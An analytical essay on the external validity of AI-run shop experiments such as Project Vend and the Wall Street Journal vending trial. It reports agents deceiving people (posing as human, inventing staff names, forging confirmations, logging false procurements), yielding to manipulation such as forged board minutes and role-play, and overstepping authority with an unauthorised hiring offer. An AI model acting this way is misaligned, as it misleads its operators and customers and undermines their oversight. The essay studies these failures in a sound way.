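# What small AI-run shops can and cannot show about future autonomous economic agents

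## What are these experiments, and what is external validity?

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can suggest a price to a shopkeeper but cannot change the price or order stock. To let a model act, developers add a scaffold, which consists of prompts that set the task, tools the model can call, a memory and sometimes helper agents. The scaffold gives the model a description of the situation. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or raise a price, and the scaffold carries it out, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. An agent is a model that works like this over many steps, with some freedom to decide what to do next.

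Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in charge of small businesses with real goods, money and people. These shop experiments attract attention because they might be followed by agents that handle far more money under far less supervision. Those future agents and their conditions are the target, meaning what people want to draw conclusions about. It is not obvious that we can learn much about the target from a small shop that sells snacks.

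### The deployments

The first shop was in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. According to Anthropic, the agent could search the web, change prices, talk to customers over the messaging service Slack and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The shop was real, but its supply side was partly simulated. The agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, a startup that tests autonomous AI, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent and sent people to restock the shelves.

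Anthropic and Andon Labs then took a similar machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern's article for the paper, republished by To Vima, describes a cabinet without sensors or locks, which Stern stocked by hand. After a week, the operators switched to a newer AI model and added a second agent as "CEO".

In April 2026 Andon Labs began running businesses open to the public. The Observer reported that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, and gave the agent a corporate card and authority over two employees. The agent at Andon Café in Stockholm went live on 18 April (Business Today, 2026) and runs on Google's Gemini (Daily Sabah). The Vendo trial at Fortune magazine was more of a purchasing job than a shop. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that had to buy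 items for people attending a conference.

| Deployment | Operator | Model | Budget | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, San Francisco, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | Anthropic employees |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom, three weeks from mid-November 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | nearly 70 journalists |
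| Andon Market, San Francisco, April 2026 | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | the public |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, April 2026 | Andon Labs | Gemini | just over $21,000 | the public |
| Vendo at Fortune, 2026 | Andon Labs | not stated | not stated | roughly 25 editors and reporters |

Andon Labs appears in every row, so the five experiments are not independent tests of the same question. If its engineers have a habit in how they write prompts or tools, that habit could affect all five results. The model, the customers and the task also change together from row to row, so we can't tell by comparing rows which of them mattered.

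SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) quotes a company statement calling Andon Market "a controlled experiment". Andon Labs controls the risk to the store's staff, whom it employs itself on guaranteed pay. "Controlled" has a different meaning in a controlled evaluation, where the experimenter sets the situation, can repeat it, and can change one factor at a time.

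### Skill and aims

Suppose a shop buys a metal cube for $50 and its agent sells it for $49. The agent may have lost track of the cost, or it may have had the cost in its notes and sold at $49 anyway because the customer asked nicely. The shop's accounts would show the same $1 loss in both cases.

Better memory would fix the first agent's problem, and memory tends to improve from one model to the next. It would not help the second agent, and making that agent more capable would only make it better at pursuing something its owner did not ask for. An agent's "aims" here are the outcomes its choices favor when it has the information and the means to choose otherwise, whether or not it has an inner life.

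An experimenter can test whether a loss comes from the agent's skill or its aims by changing one thing at a time. The experimenter first shows the agent the cost price when it makes an offer. If the loss disappears, the problem was skill. The experimenter then keeps the cost price in view and varies only whether the customer pleads. If the agent loses money only when the customer pleads, that is evidence about its aims. It is not quite proof, because the agent may wrongly calculate that a discount will win a loyal customer, and that poor business judgment would also be a problem of skill.

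The published accounts rarely allow this separation. Anthropic attributes many of the office shop's mistakes to missing scaffolding, and then gives as its first example a speculation that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. The example is about aims and the heading is about skill. (That a better prompt might suppress the tendency does not turn it into a lack of skill.)

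Some incidents are easier to classify. The Observer reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, for no apparent purpose. The same agent posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol license, because it believed officials would give priority to a human. That deception did serve its task, and a more skilled agent would have deceived more effectively. Even so, the reason a model gives for an act may not match the process that produced it. The Vendo agent's behavior falls between these two cases. According to Lichtenberg, it recorded items as procured when they were not while it was handling dozens of simultaneous requests. Overload would explain the false records, but so would a tendency to report success regardless of the facts.

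### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how confidently we can say what caused an experiment's result. If a shop starts making money in the same month that it gets a new model and a new prompt and its customers get bored, the improvement is real, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Profit is a poor measure of an agent's aims, as the metal cube illustrates, and an imperfect measure even of its skill. Rent alone would use up Andon Market's $100,000 in a little over thirteen months, so the shop's balance sheet reflects San Francisco rents as well as the agent's judgment.

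External validity is how far a result holds for other agents, people, settings and outcomes. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the Fortune conference that full replacement of the human organization was zero years away for a vending business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. This claim extrapolates from shops to other settings, and it concerns only skill. An agent could be competent to run Walmart but have aims that nobody would want the company's manager to have.

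The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach listed four things that may differ between a study and its target: units, treatments, outcomes and settings. In a shop experiment, the unit is the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together. The treatment is what the operator does to it, including the instruction to make a profit, the sum of money provided and the degree of supervision. Outcomes are whatever someone records, such as discounts, profit or false statements. The setting includes the customers, the premises and the law. All four differ between a shop run from an office fridge and a future purchasing agent with a budget of millions. Cronbach thought that the people who pay for a study usually care about conditions it did not sample, so he gave priority to external validity. The psychologist Donald Campbell put internal validity first, because there is little point in asking how widely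 a finding applies before knowing what the finding is. For the shops, Campbell's ordering seems right for claims about causes, which include most claims about an agent's aims.

### When a result can travel

Any two situations differ in endless ways, so a list of differences can discredit any inference from one to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers like to cite such differences as threats to validity because doing so looks prudent, while anyone who states the assumptions that would permit an inference invites attack. They set out to state those assumptions.

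Their example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, a researcher can keep the age-specific results from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P∗(z)

The asterisk marks the target. In a shop, let x be a change the operator makes, such as a rule that the agent must look up the cost before it quotes a price. The notation do(x) means that the operator imposed the rule, not that some agents happened to follow it. Let y be a sale below cost, and let z be the type of customer, either good-faith (wants to buy something) or adversarial (is trying to make the agent misbehave). P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of a sale below cost for each type of customer in the shop under the rule, and P∗(z) is the share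 of each type in the target. Σ_z multiplies these two for each type and adds up the results. The left-hand side is the rate of below-cost sales to expect in the target with the rule in force.

In an invented example, the agent under the rule sells below cost to 5 percent of good-faith customers and 40 percent of adversarial ones. In an office where 70 percent of customers are adversarial, the overall rate is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 29.5 percent. In a target where 10 percent are adversarial, it is 8.5 percent. The overall office rate would be a badly misleading forecast for the target, but the office rates for each customer type, weighted by the target's customer mix, give a sound one. External validity therefore should not mean finding the same overall rate in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim treat matching results as a special case, which they call direct transportability.

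The forecast rests on several conditions, chiefly what Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissibility, where S stands for everything that makes the two populations different. Once x and z are fixed, y must be independent of S, written Y ⊥ S | Z, X, in a causal diagram without the arrows that lead into X. In the shop, this means the agent would treat a good-faith customer at the fridge the same way as a good-faith customer in the target. If larger sums make the agent more careful, the condition fails unless z also includes the size of the sum.

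Whether results carry over also depends on what kind of variable z is. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which in their example is correlated with age but has no effect of its own. If New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, people of equal skill in the two cities differ in age, and the skill-specific results no longer carry over. Haggling is plausibly a similar variable in a shop. Someone who haggles with the fridge in an AI company's office is probably playing, whereas someone who says the same words in a wholesale market wants a lower price. An analyst who weighted by haggling instead of intent would get the wrong answer, and might not be able to detect the error from the data alone, because the same data can fit both causal explanations.

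The treatment may also change z. For example, a shop that becomes generous may draw more pranksters. In that case, the weights must be P∗(z | do(x)), the mix of customers the target would have with the treatment in place, rather than P∗(z), the mix it had before.

The shops meet these conditions poorly. Their operators did not randomize anything, so they have no clean estimate of P(y | do(x), z). Some values of z, such as a supplier negotiating a million-dollar contract, never occurred in a shop, and reweighting cannot supply the missing results. P∗(z) should come from observing the target, which does not exist yet. The most serious problem is that the target will run on different models. A new model may change how the agent treats every type of customer. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, this is an arrow from S directly into the outcome, and adjusting the mix of customers does not remove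 it. The formula is mostly useful here for identifying which of these missing pieces a forecast implicitly assumes.

### What economists learned from their own laboratories

Economists have had a version of this argument about people. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, asked whether the generosity that volunteers show in laboratory games exists outside. They proposed that a person i choosing an action a weighs two things:

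U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

W is the effect on the person's wealth, M is the moral cost or benefit of the act, v is the stakes, n is the social norm against the act, and s is the degree of scrutiny. Laboratories differ from markets in scrutiny, stakes, the context of a decision, and who chooses to take part. Since people in a laboratory know someone is watching and the sums are small, M should count for more there than in most markets.

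The best-known evidence comes from sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were being studied. There, price and quality were barely related, except when a buyer could have the card graded and might come back. Anonymity also made people less generous in another experiment that Levitt and List cite: 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. The evidence on stakes is more mixed. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share that people offered from 40 to 20 percent, but another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

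By these criteria, the office shop and the newsroom machine resemble a laboratory. The customers knew it was an experiment, they were there because they worked for an AI company or a newspaper, and most purchases were small. Levitt and List say that data from natural settings call for the same caution as laboratory data, so real sales are not enough to show that a result generalizes.

Levitt and List's theory applies directly to the customers, who are people, but only by analogy to the agent. For the agent, W would be the profit the operator assigned it to pursue, and M would be whatever else its choices favor, including eagerness to please, the tendency to grant customers' wishes at the expense of profit. Levitt and List expect W to matter more relative to M as the stakes rise, but the evidence on humans doesn't show that a trained model behaves that way.

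Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, replied to Levitt and List with three arguments, which *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarizes and criticizes. First, he distinguished a "policy view", on which an experiment's value depends on what it can forecast about a particular setting, from a "scientific view", on which all kinds of experiments test general principles and no single experiment needs to match a particular setting outside the lab. Second, he argued that most of the features Levitt and List object to are common laboratory practices that experimenters can change. Third, he argued that where researchers had closely matched a laboratory design to a field setting, the results mostly agreed. List was not persuaded, and he and Al-Ubaydli answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions in either direction would have to wait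 for more field experiments that connect laboratory and field settings.

The scientific view does little to defend the shops, because their operators want forecasts. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the goal is to understand how models behave in situations he expects to become common. Given that goal, the policy view is the right standard.

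### Showing that something can happen

A more modest use of an artificial experiment is to show what can occur, even if it rarely does. The psychologist Douglas Mook, in "In Defense of External Invalidity" (1983), objected that critics often fault a study for failing to generalize when its author never meant it to. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth dummy rather than the wire one that fed them. Caged laboratory monkeys are not typical of monkeys in the wild, but the result still counted against the theory that infants grow attached to whatever feeds them.

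A result of this kind is an existence finding. A single case is enough to establish it, without P∗(z) or representative customers, provided that the event happened and is described correctly. Anthropic roughly took this view of an episode in which the office shop's agent claimed for a time to be human. The company declined to predict an economy full of such agents and took the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be over long runs. Existence findings don't show how often a behavior occurs, and failing to find a behavior in one setting doesn't rule it out in another. Even if no agent embezzles from a snack fridge, one might embezzle from a bank. Each finding also applies to a particular model and scaffold, so extending it to later systems requires some reason to think that the cause is still there.

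Mook added that an artificial setting can sometimes strengthen a generalization. An agent that keeps its prices while a roomful of people try hard to break it has passed a harder test than a week of ordinary trade.

Even to show that an agent can have a particular aim, we need more than its sales records. One receipt is enough to show that an agent can lose money on a sale, but showing that an agent can put a customer's pleasure above its assigned profit also requires evidence that it had the cost price in view when it made the offer.

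## What happened in the office shop, and why?

The office shop, Project Vend, is the oldest of the deployments, and Anthropic has reported on two phases of it. The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic then rebuilt it with newer models, better tools and an AI manager, and after that it rarely lost money in a given week. The agent gave a lot away in both phases, which raises the question of whether eagerness to please caused the losses or the agent was just bad at the job.

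### The first month

*Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the first phase, includes part of the prompt given to the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. According to the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had the task of making profits by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The rest of the excerpt lists some addresses, the number of products that fit in a slot, and Andon Labs' hourly charge for physical work, and includes a request to be concise. The excerpt contains no rule about discounts, refunds or free goods, and no target for profit margins. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

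In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Petersson and Backlund of Andon Labs said they built the first version in about three days, mostly from the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. The agent's email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. Petersson and Backlund expected the agent to choose snacks based on sales figures. If a customer asked for something unusual, they wanted it to wait and see whether five other people asked too. They had not planned for special orders, but the agent acted more like an assistant that fetched whatever each person requested.

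Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes, which became an office craze after an employee jokingly asked for one. The agent ordered around 40 cubes, quoted prices without looking up what they cost, and sold most of them at a loss. An average loss of about $5 a cube would account for nearly all of the month's decline.

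Employees also talked the agent into giving them discount codes. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that they often appealed to fairness, pointing out that a colleague already had a code. Many others then used the discounts to lower prices the agent had already quoted them. The agent also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why the shop had a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff when 99 percent of its customers were Anthropic staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

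The agent did refuse when employees tried to buy methamphetamine or get instructions for making harmful substances. So it could disappoint a customer, at least when the request was of a kind that Anthropic trains its models to refuse.

The agent also made mistakes that pleased no one. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

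On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Petersson and Backlund attributed the quarrel to Backlund's short, informal messages, which the agent considered unprofessional. The agent also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

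The agent then began to present itself as a person to customers. On the morning of 1 April it told them that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting with security, which never happened, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It gave the puzzled employees this explanation and went back to normal. Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours.

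Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but mentions that the agent had noticed some real deception in its setup. For instance, its operators had told it that it was using email when it was using Slack. Petersson guessed that the invented meeting notes happened to cancel out the earlier text in the model's context. The agent threatened its supplier and argued with its customers, so eagerness to please is a poor description of its behavior here.

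### The rebuilt shop

Anthropic published *Project Vend* (2025), its report on phase two, that December. Anthropic had still not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defenses against manipulation, but it had changed most other things.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Purchase costs | not always in view | always visible in the inventory system |
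| Customer records | the agent's own notes | a database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Quotes | often given without research | prompts require a check of price and delivery time |
| Web access | search | search and a browser |
| Payment | Venmo and self-checkout | also links for collecting money before ordering |
| Other agents | none | a "CEO" and a merchandise designer |
| Premises | one fridge in San Francisco | two machines in San Francisco, one each in New York and London |

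The CEO was a second agent, called Seymour Cash, running on the same underlying model as Claudius. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs added it because Claudius was not giving priority to money, and that they prompted it very hard to care about profit. Cash could set Claudius goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. One of Cash's messages said that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50 percent. (The same message put the gap to its revenue target at $12,287.25, when by its own figures the gap was $12,350.80.)

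After Cash arrived as CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Backlund said Cash's strictness wore off through repeated exchanges. Cash would begin by defending the margins, Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would allow an exception, until eventually the two agents held the same view. Some nights they talked until morning, on topics that included "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of its CEO.

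Anthropic gave more credit to the required checks. Once Claudius had to research a product before answering, its prices went up, its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic thinks the separate merchandise agent also helped by leaving Claudius free to sell food and drinks.

The agents still had little idea of what a small shop could sensibly agree to. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was enthusiastic and suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of its price estimates. It proposed that the customer buy the onions elsewhere in January and settle the difference between the market price and the fixed price with the shop. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140 on goods it never handled, and Cash had not charged a fee for taking that risk. Another employee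 then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans this sort of contract, and Cash canceled it.

Another time, an employee reported shoplifting. Claudius proposed to message the unidentified thieves and demand payment, then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Eagerness to please would not explain such a low offer. In both incidents, Claudius seems to have been ignorant of the law and ready to act on any idea that came up in conversation.

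### Too many changes at once

The shop's finances improved, but nobody can say which change was responsible. Anthropic says the phases were not clearly separated, because it kept modifying the setup. The model, the tools, the prompts and the customers all changed, and the staff were getting tired of pressing the agent for deals.

If each of those four factors could only be old or new, there would be sixteen possible shops. Comparing the all-old shop with the all-new one shows the joint effect of the four changes, but not how much each contributed. The factors may also well interact. For example, a visible purchase price might help a great deal, but only if the model uses it.

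The changes came at different times, which helps slightly in separating their effects. Anthropic's profit chart marks when the customer database was added and when each new location opened, so readers can look for a jump after each. But weekly profits in a business this small probably depend on a few orders. The chart also combines all the locations, so each opening adds customers who are new to the agent as well as new sales.

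Some of the gain may have had nothing to do with the agent. Anthropic notes that certain tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. Phase one is also a low baseline, because one craze caused its steepest loss. An unchanged agent would quite likely have had a better month once the craze had passed.

Anthropic had no comparison shop. If it had left one fridge under the old agent during the same months, with similar customers, the difference between the two would have shown what the rebuilding achieved. It also had no shop run by a person. A person might also have lost money and handed out a few discounts, because they would have had to compete with free Coke Zero and sell to colleagues who found it funny to get things for nothing. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that any adult could run a vending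 machine, which is surely true in general but doesn't establish how well a person would have done in that office.

### What each explanation predicts

Total profit can't separate the possible causes, so the evidence has to come mainly from the details of who got what, and when. After phase one, Anthropic only speculated that helpfulness training had caused the discounts. By December it suspected that many of the agents' problems came from that training, and compared the agents to a friend who just wants to be nice. If this is right, losses should occur mainly when a customer asks for something, and they should continue even when the agent knows its costs. Banning one form of generosity should also leave the others in place.

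Helpfulness training clearly doesn't explain some of what happened. With the Irn-Bru, the same action would have pleased the customer and made a profit, but the agent didn't take it. Petersson also recalled an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in the bank. When the order failed, it bought three, which left it with about $100. That behavior can be explained without a customer charming the agent. Helpfulness training therefore explains at most the discounts, giveaways and cheap quotes, and each rival explanation could partly account for those too.

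**Missing cost data.** An agent that doesn't know what a cube costs will sometimes sell it too cheaply, and should stop when it can see the cost. Phase two roughly bore this out. Costs became visible, checks became compulsory, prices rose, and weeks with a negative margin mostly disappeared. Ignorance probably explains a good share of the cube losses. (It may not explain the hats with the shop's own name on them, which sold very cheaply in phase two for reasons that Anthropic couldn't fully identify.)

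The reported errors favored customers, but this could happen even if the agent was ignorant and guessed too high as often as too low. Customers turn down high quotes and accept low ones, so even unbiased guesses would lead to a string of sales at a loss. Anthropic has not published every quote the agent made, including the ones nobody accepted, and without them we can't tell whether its guesses leaned toward the customer.

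Missing cost data explains the free cube much less well, because the agent did not need to know the purchase price to work out that a price of zero would lose money.

A case in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell ignorance from generosity, even when the agent has the numbers in front of it. The report covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run on six models. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" and offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked to buy a thousand. The agent first misread the order as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been fair. After the customer corrected it, the agent accurately restated the deal as $50,000 of credit for $1,000, called it an incredible investment, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

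Here the agent had written both figures down itself, which is nearly enough to show that it put the customer's pleasure above the profit. But it described the $1,000 as capital and seems not to have counted the $50,000 as something it would owe, which is a bookkeeping error. During the same promotion it agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent estimated its costs at about $493,345 against $40 of revenue and asked Andon Labs whether it should revise the orders. It could presumably have made that estimate before anyone asked.

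**Weak memory.** The discounts returned within days, as one would expect if the decision to end them had dropped out of the agent's context. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in phase one. If forgetting caused the relapses, better records should have prevented them, and discounts did become much rarer after Anthropic added the database and reminders. The exceptions that Cash approved are harder to explain by forgetting. Claudius remembered to ask for permission, Cash's main instruction was to make a profit, and the two agents discussed the margin before giving it up.

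A subtler version of the memory explanation fits better. Petersson suggested that when the agents talked for hours, their own messages filled the context and crowded out everything else. The instruction to make a profit would still be there, but only as a few lines among thousands. If so, the problem was partly one of attention, and it would be less severe in a model that handled long contexts better.

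One possible explanation is that the instructions were vague. The original prompt told the agent to make profits but not how to respond when a colleague asked for 25 percent off. A reasonable reader could even conclude that an office shop should keep the office staff happy. If this explanation is right, clear rules should solve the problem, and Anthropic does say that better prompts helped reduce unwise discounts.

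Vague instructions probably don't fully explain the discounts, because Andon Labs reports that agents commonly gave them even after it had explicitly instructed them not to. It also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible, helped counteract customers' constant requests. The reminder contained little new information. If repetition is enough to change an agent's decisions, then how much weight it gives to profit depends a good deal on what it has read recently, and in a shop most of that comes from customers.

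The shop may have lost money mainly because staff kept testing the agent. In *Project Vend*, an early reaction on his blog, Willison wondered whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine, and they did trick it. Andon Labs says that in most deployments people tried to fool or manipulate the agent several times a day. If this testing was the main cause, losses should fall whenever the testers lose interest, even if the agent stays the same.

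Phase two can't rule this out. The number of discounts D equals the number of requests N multiplied by the share q that the agent grants:

D = N × q

Suppose the shop used to receive 100 discount requests a week and grant 50. An 80 percent fall in discounts would leave 10 a week. The agent may still receive 100 requests and now grant only a tenth of them, which would make it much firmer, or it may receive only 20 and still grant half, which would make it no firmer than before. Anthropic published the fall in discounts and said that the pressure for deals had eased, but gave no figures for the number of requests.

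The testers could only exploit a weakness that was already there, however, so they don't really compete with eagerness to please as an explanation. They affected how often that weakness lost the shop money. Backlund said that the agent usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story built up over ten or more. Few people who just want a drink will write ten messages to save a dollar, so the testers may also have exposed more of the weakness than ordinary customers would.

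### From discounts to refunds

In phase two, the agents shifted from discounts to refunds and store credits. The obvious interpretation is that the CEO restricted discounts, so the agents found another way to be generous. We would expect something like this from agents trained to be helpful, but not from agents that only lacked cost data, because a refund costs the shop the full sale price no matter what it paid for the item.

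Anthropic published only relative changes in discounts and refunds, so we can't tell whether the agents became more or less generous overall. For example, a shop that granted 100 discounts worth $2 each and 5 refunds worth $10 each would give away $250. If discounts then fell by 80 percent and refunds tripled, the total would drop to $190. If the shop had started with 10 refunds instead, the same changes would have raised the total from $300 to $340.

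Refunds might also rise for ordinary reasons. In phase two the agent could collect payment before placing an order, and an order that never arrives requires a refund only if the customer has already paid. Longer delivery times may have led to more cancellations. The business was also expanding, and more sales lead to more refunds even if the refund policy stays the same.

The agents may also have been applying their rules literally. Cash's message restricted prices and margins, and a refund changes neither. That could explain why refunds continued after the crackdown, though it doesn't obviously explain why they tripled.

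The refunds would be strong evidence that the agents were eager to please if they had gone to people with no good claim to one, especially people who had just failed to get a discount. Anthropic has not published the reasons for the refunds. We would expect roughly the same shift from a growing shop that takes payment in advance as from agents that are eager to please, so the shift is only weak evidence of eagerness.

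Cash's approval rate is better evidence than the number of discounts because it does not automatically rise and fall with the number of customers asking. But it depends on which cases Claudius passed on. If most of them concerned late or faulty goods, a strict human manager might also have approved 89 percent. Backlund said Cash would give way after hearing about a customer's difficulties, which suggests that many cases were less clear-cut, but he was describing a pattern from memory and gave no count.

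### A trait of the model?

These agents probably were eager to please. The strongest evidence is that they gave discounts against explicit instructions, which neither missing costs nor a vague prompt explains. The tendency was also not confined to one model. Andon Labs describes all of its agents as very sycophantic, meaning that they flatter and give in to the people they talk to.

One of its examples includes a record of the model's reasoning. Petersson asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team that did not exist. When he asked for the team's names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no real names and that the user wanted some, and then made up four. The shop lost no money by this, so it isn't an example of sacrificing profit, and a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Still,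 the record is closer to direct evidence about the model's aims than a sale at a loss is.

Andon Labs goes further and says that practically all the deception it found was an agent making something up to please a customer, which seems too broad. In another of its examples, an agent running GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept defending the claim while an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying and threatened to shut it down. In a similar case, an agent forged an order confirmation, and Backlund thought it was trying to justify something it had said earlier. An agent that sticks to its story when accused may be trying to be consistent more than to please.

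Attributing the tendency to the model alone, rather than to the model and scaffold together, requires a further inference, because all of these agents worked inside software from Andon Labs, talked to customers over chat, and met people who were trying to fool them. Prompts, required checks and reminders all seemed to change how much the agents gave away. The tendency could still be a trait of the model, since people with a weakness for flattery can also follow a checklist, but its size in the office shop is not a fixed property of Claude that would carry over to a different scaffold.

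The claim about training has the least evidence behind it. It is plausible, because developers train assistants to do what users ask, and customers in a chat channel look a lot like users. But Petersson offered his version only as a hypothesis, that the models are helpful assistants "deep down". He also had the impression that Grok, xAI's model, was harder to trick than Claude. If so, differences in training may matter, but he had no figures, and the two models ran shops in different offices. No one has reported a direct test, which would give the same shop and the same requests to two versions of one model, only one of them trained to be helpful.

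## How much do joking and hostile customers distort the results?

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick the agent in their office shop and were starting to lose interest. Anthropic wanted new people to attack it, so it gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, whose newsroom it called an adversarial environment it did not control. The reporters did so well that the agent's failure became a news story. But future agents with large budgets will probably deal mostly with good-faith customers and a few adversarial ones who want money rather than amusement. Tests in a newsroom full of jokers could therefore make such agents look much worse than they will be, or in some ways better.

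### The newsroom trial

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern's account of the three weeks, reports that the agent started with $1,000. In the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Stern had to approve every purchase. The second version could place orders of up to $80 each by itself.

At first only a handful of colleagues could talk to the agent. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, and it turned down cigarettes as unsuitable for an office machine. Then Stern opened the chat channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. The agent responded by announcing a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's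 director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and the agent set all its prices to zero.

Around the same time, someone convinced the agent that the PlayStation would be useful for marketing, so it ordered the console after all. It also ordered a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and gave everything away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The paper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the headline's figure of hundreds of dollars. Under the first version's rules, these purchases needed Stern's approval, so a supervisor who wanted to protect the money could have stopped them.

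After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs brought in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long came back with a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added forged board minutes, according to which the board had suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

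Both agents spotted the forgery. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated and seemed to be an attempt at fraud. Cash replied that Long should get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and told Claudius not to act on the minutes until a board member had verified them. After more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. Stern doesn't mention any of the four colleagues confirming the meeting.

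Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers its users. The reporters' target was therefore a little easier to manipulate than the commercial product.

It is unclear how much the forgery reveals about the agents' aims. A human manager who gives away the stock because they believe the board has abolished profit is doing what the owners seem to want. Their mistake is gullibility, which is mostly a failure of skill. Long's case is harder to interpret because both agents had recognized the fraud before they gave in. They may have come to believe the papers, or they may have acted on them without believing them, and only the second would reveal much about their aims.

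### A similar agent with other customers

The office shop was doing much better by this time. In August, Andon Labs had written that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. But Petersson later told Lichtenberg that about six months after it was installed, the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring".

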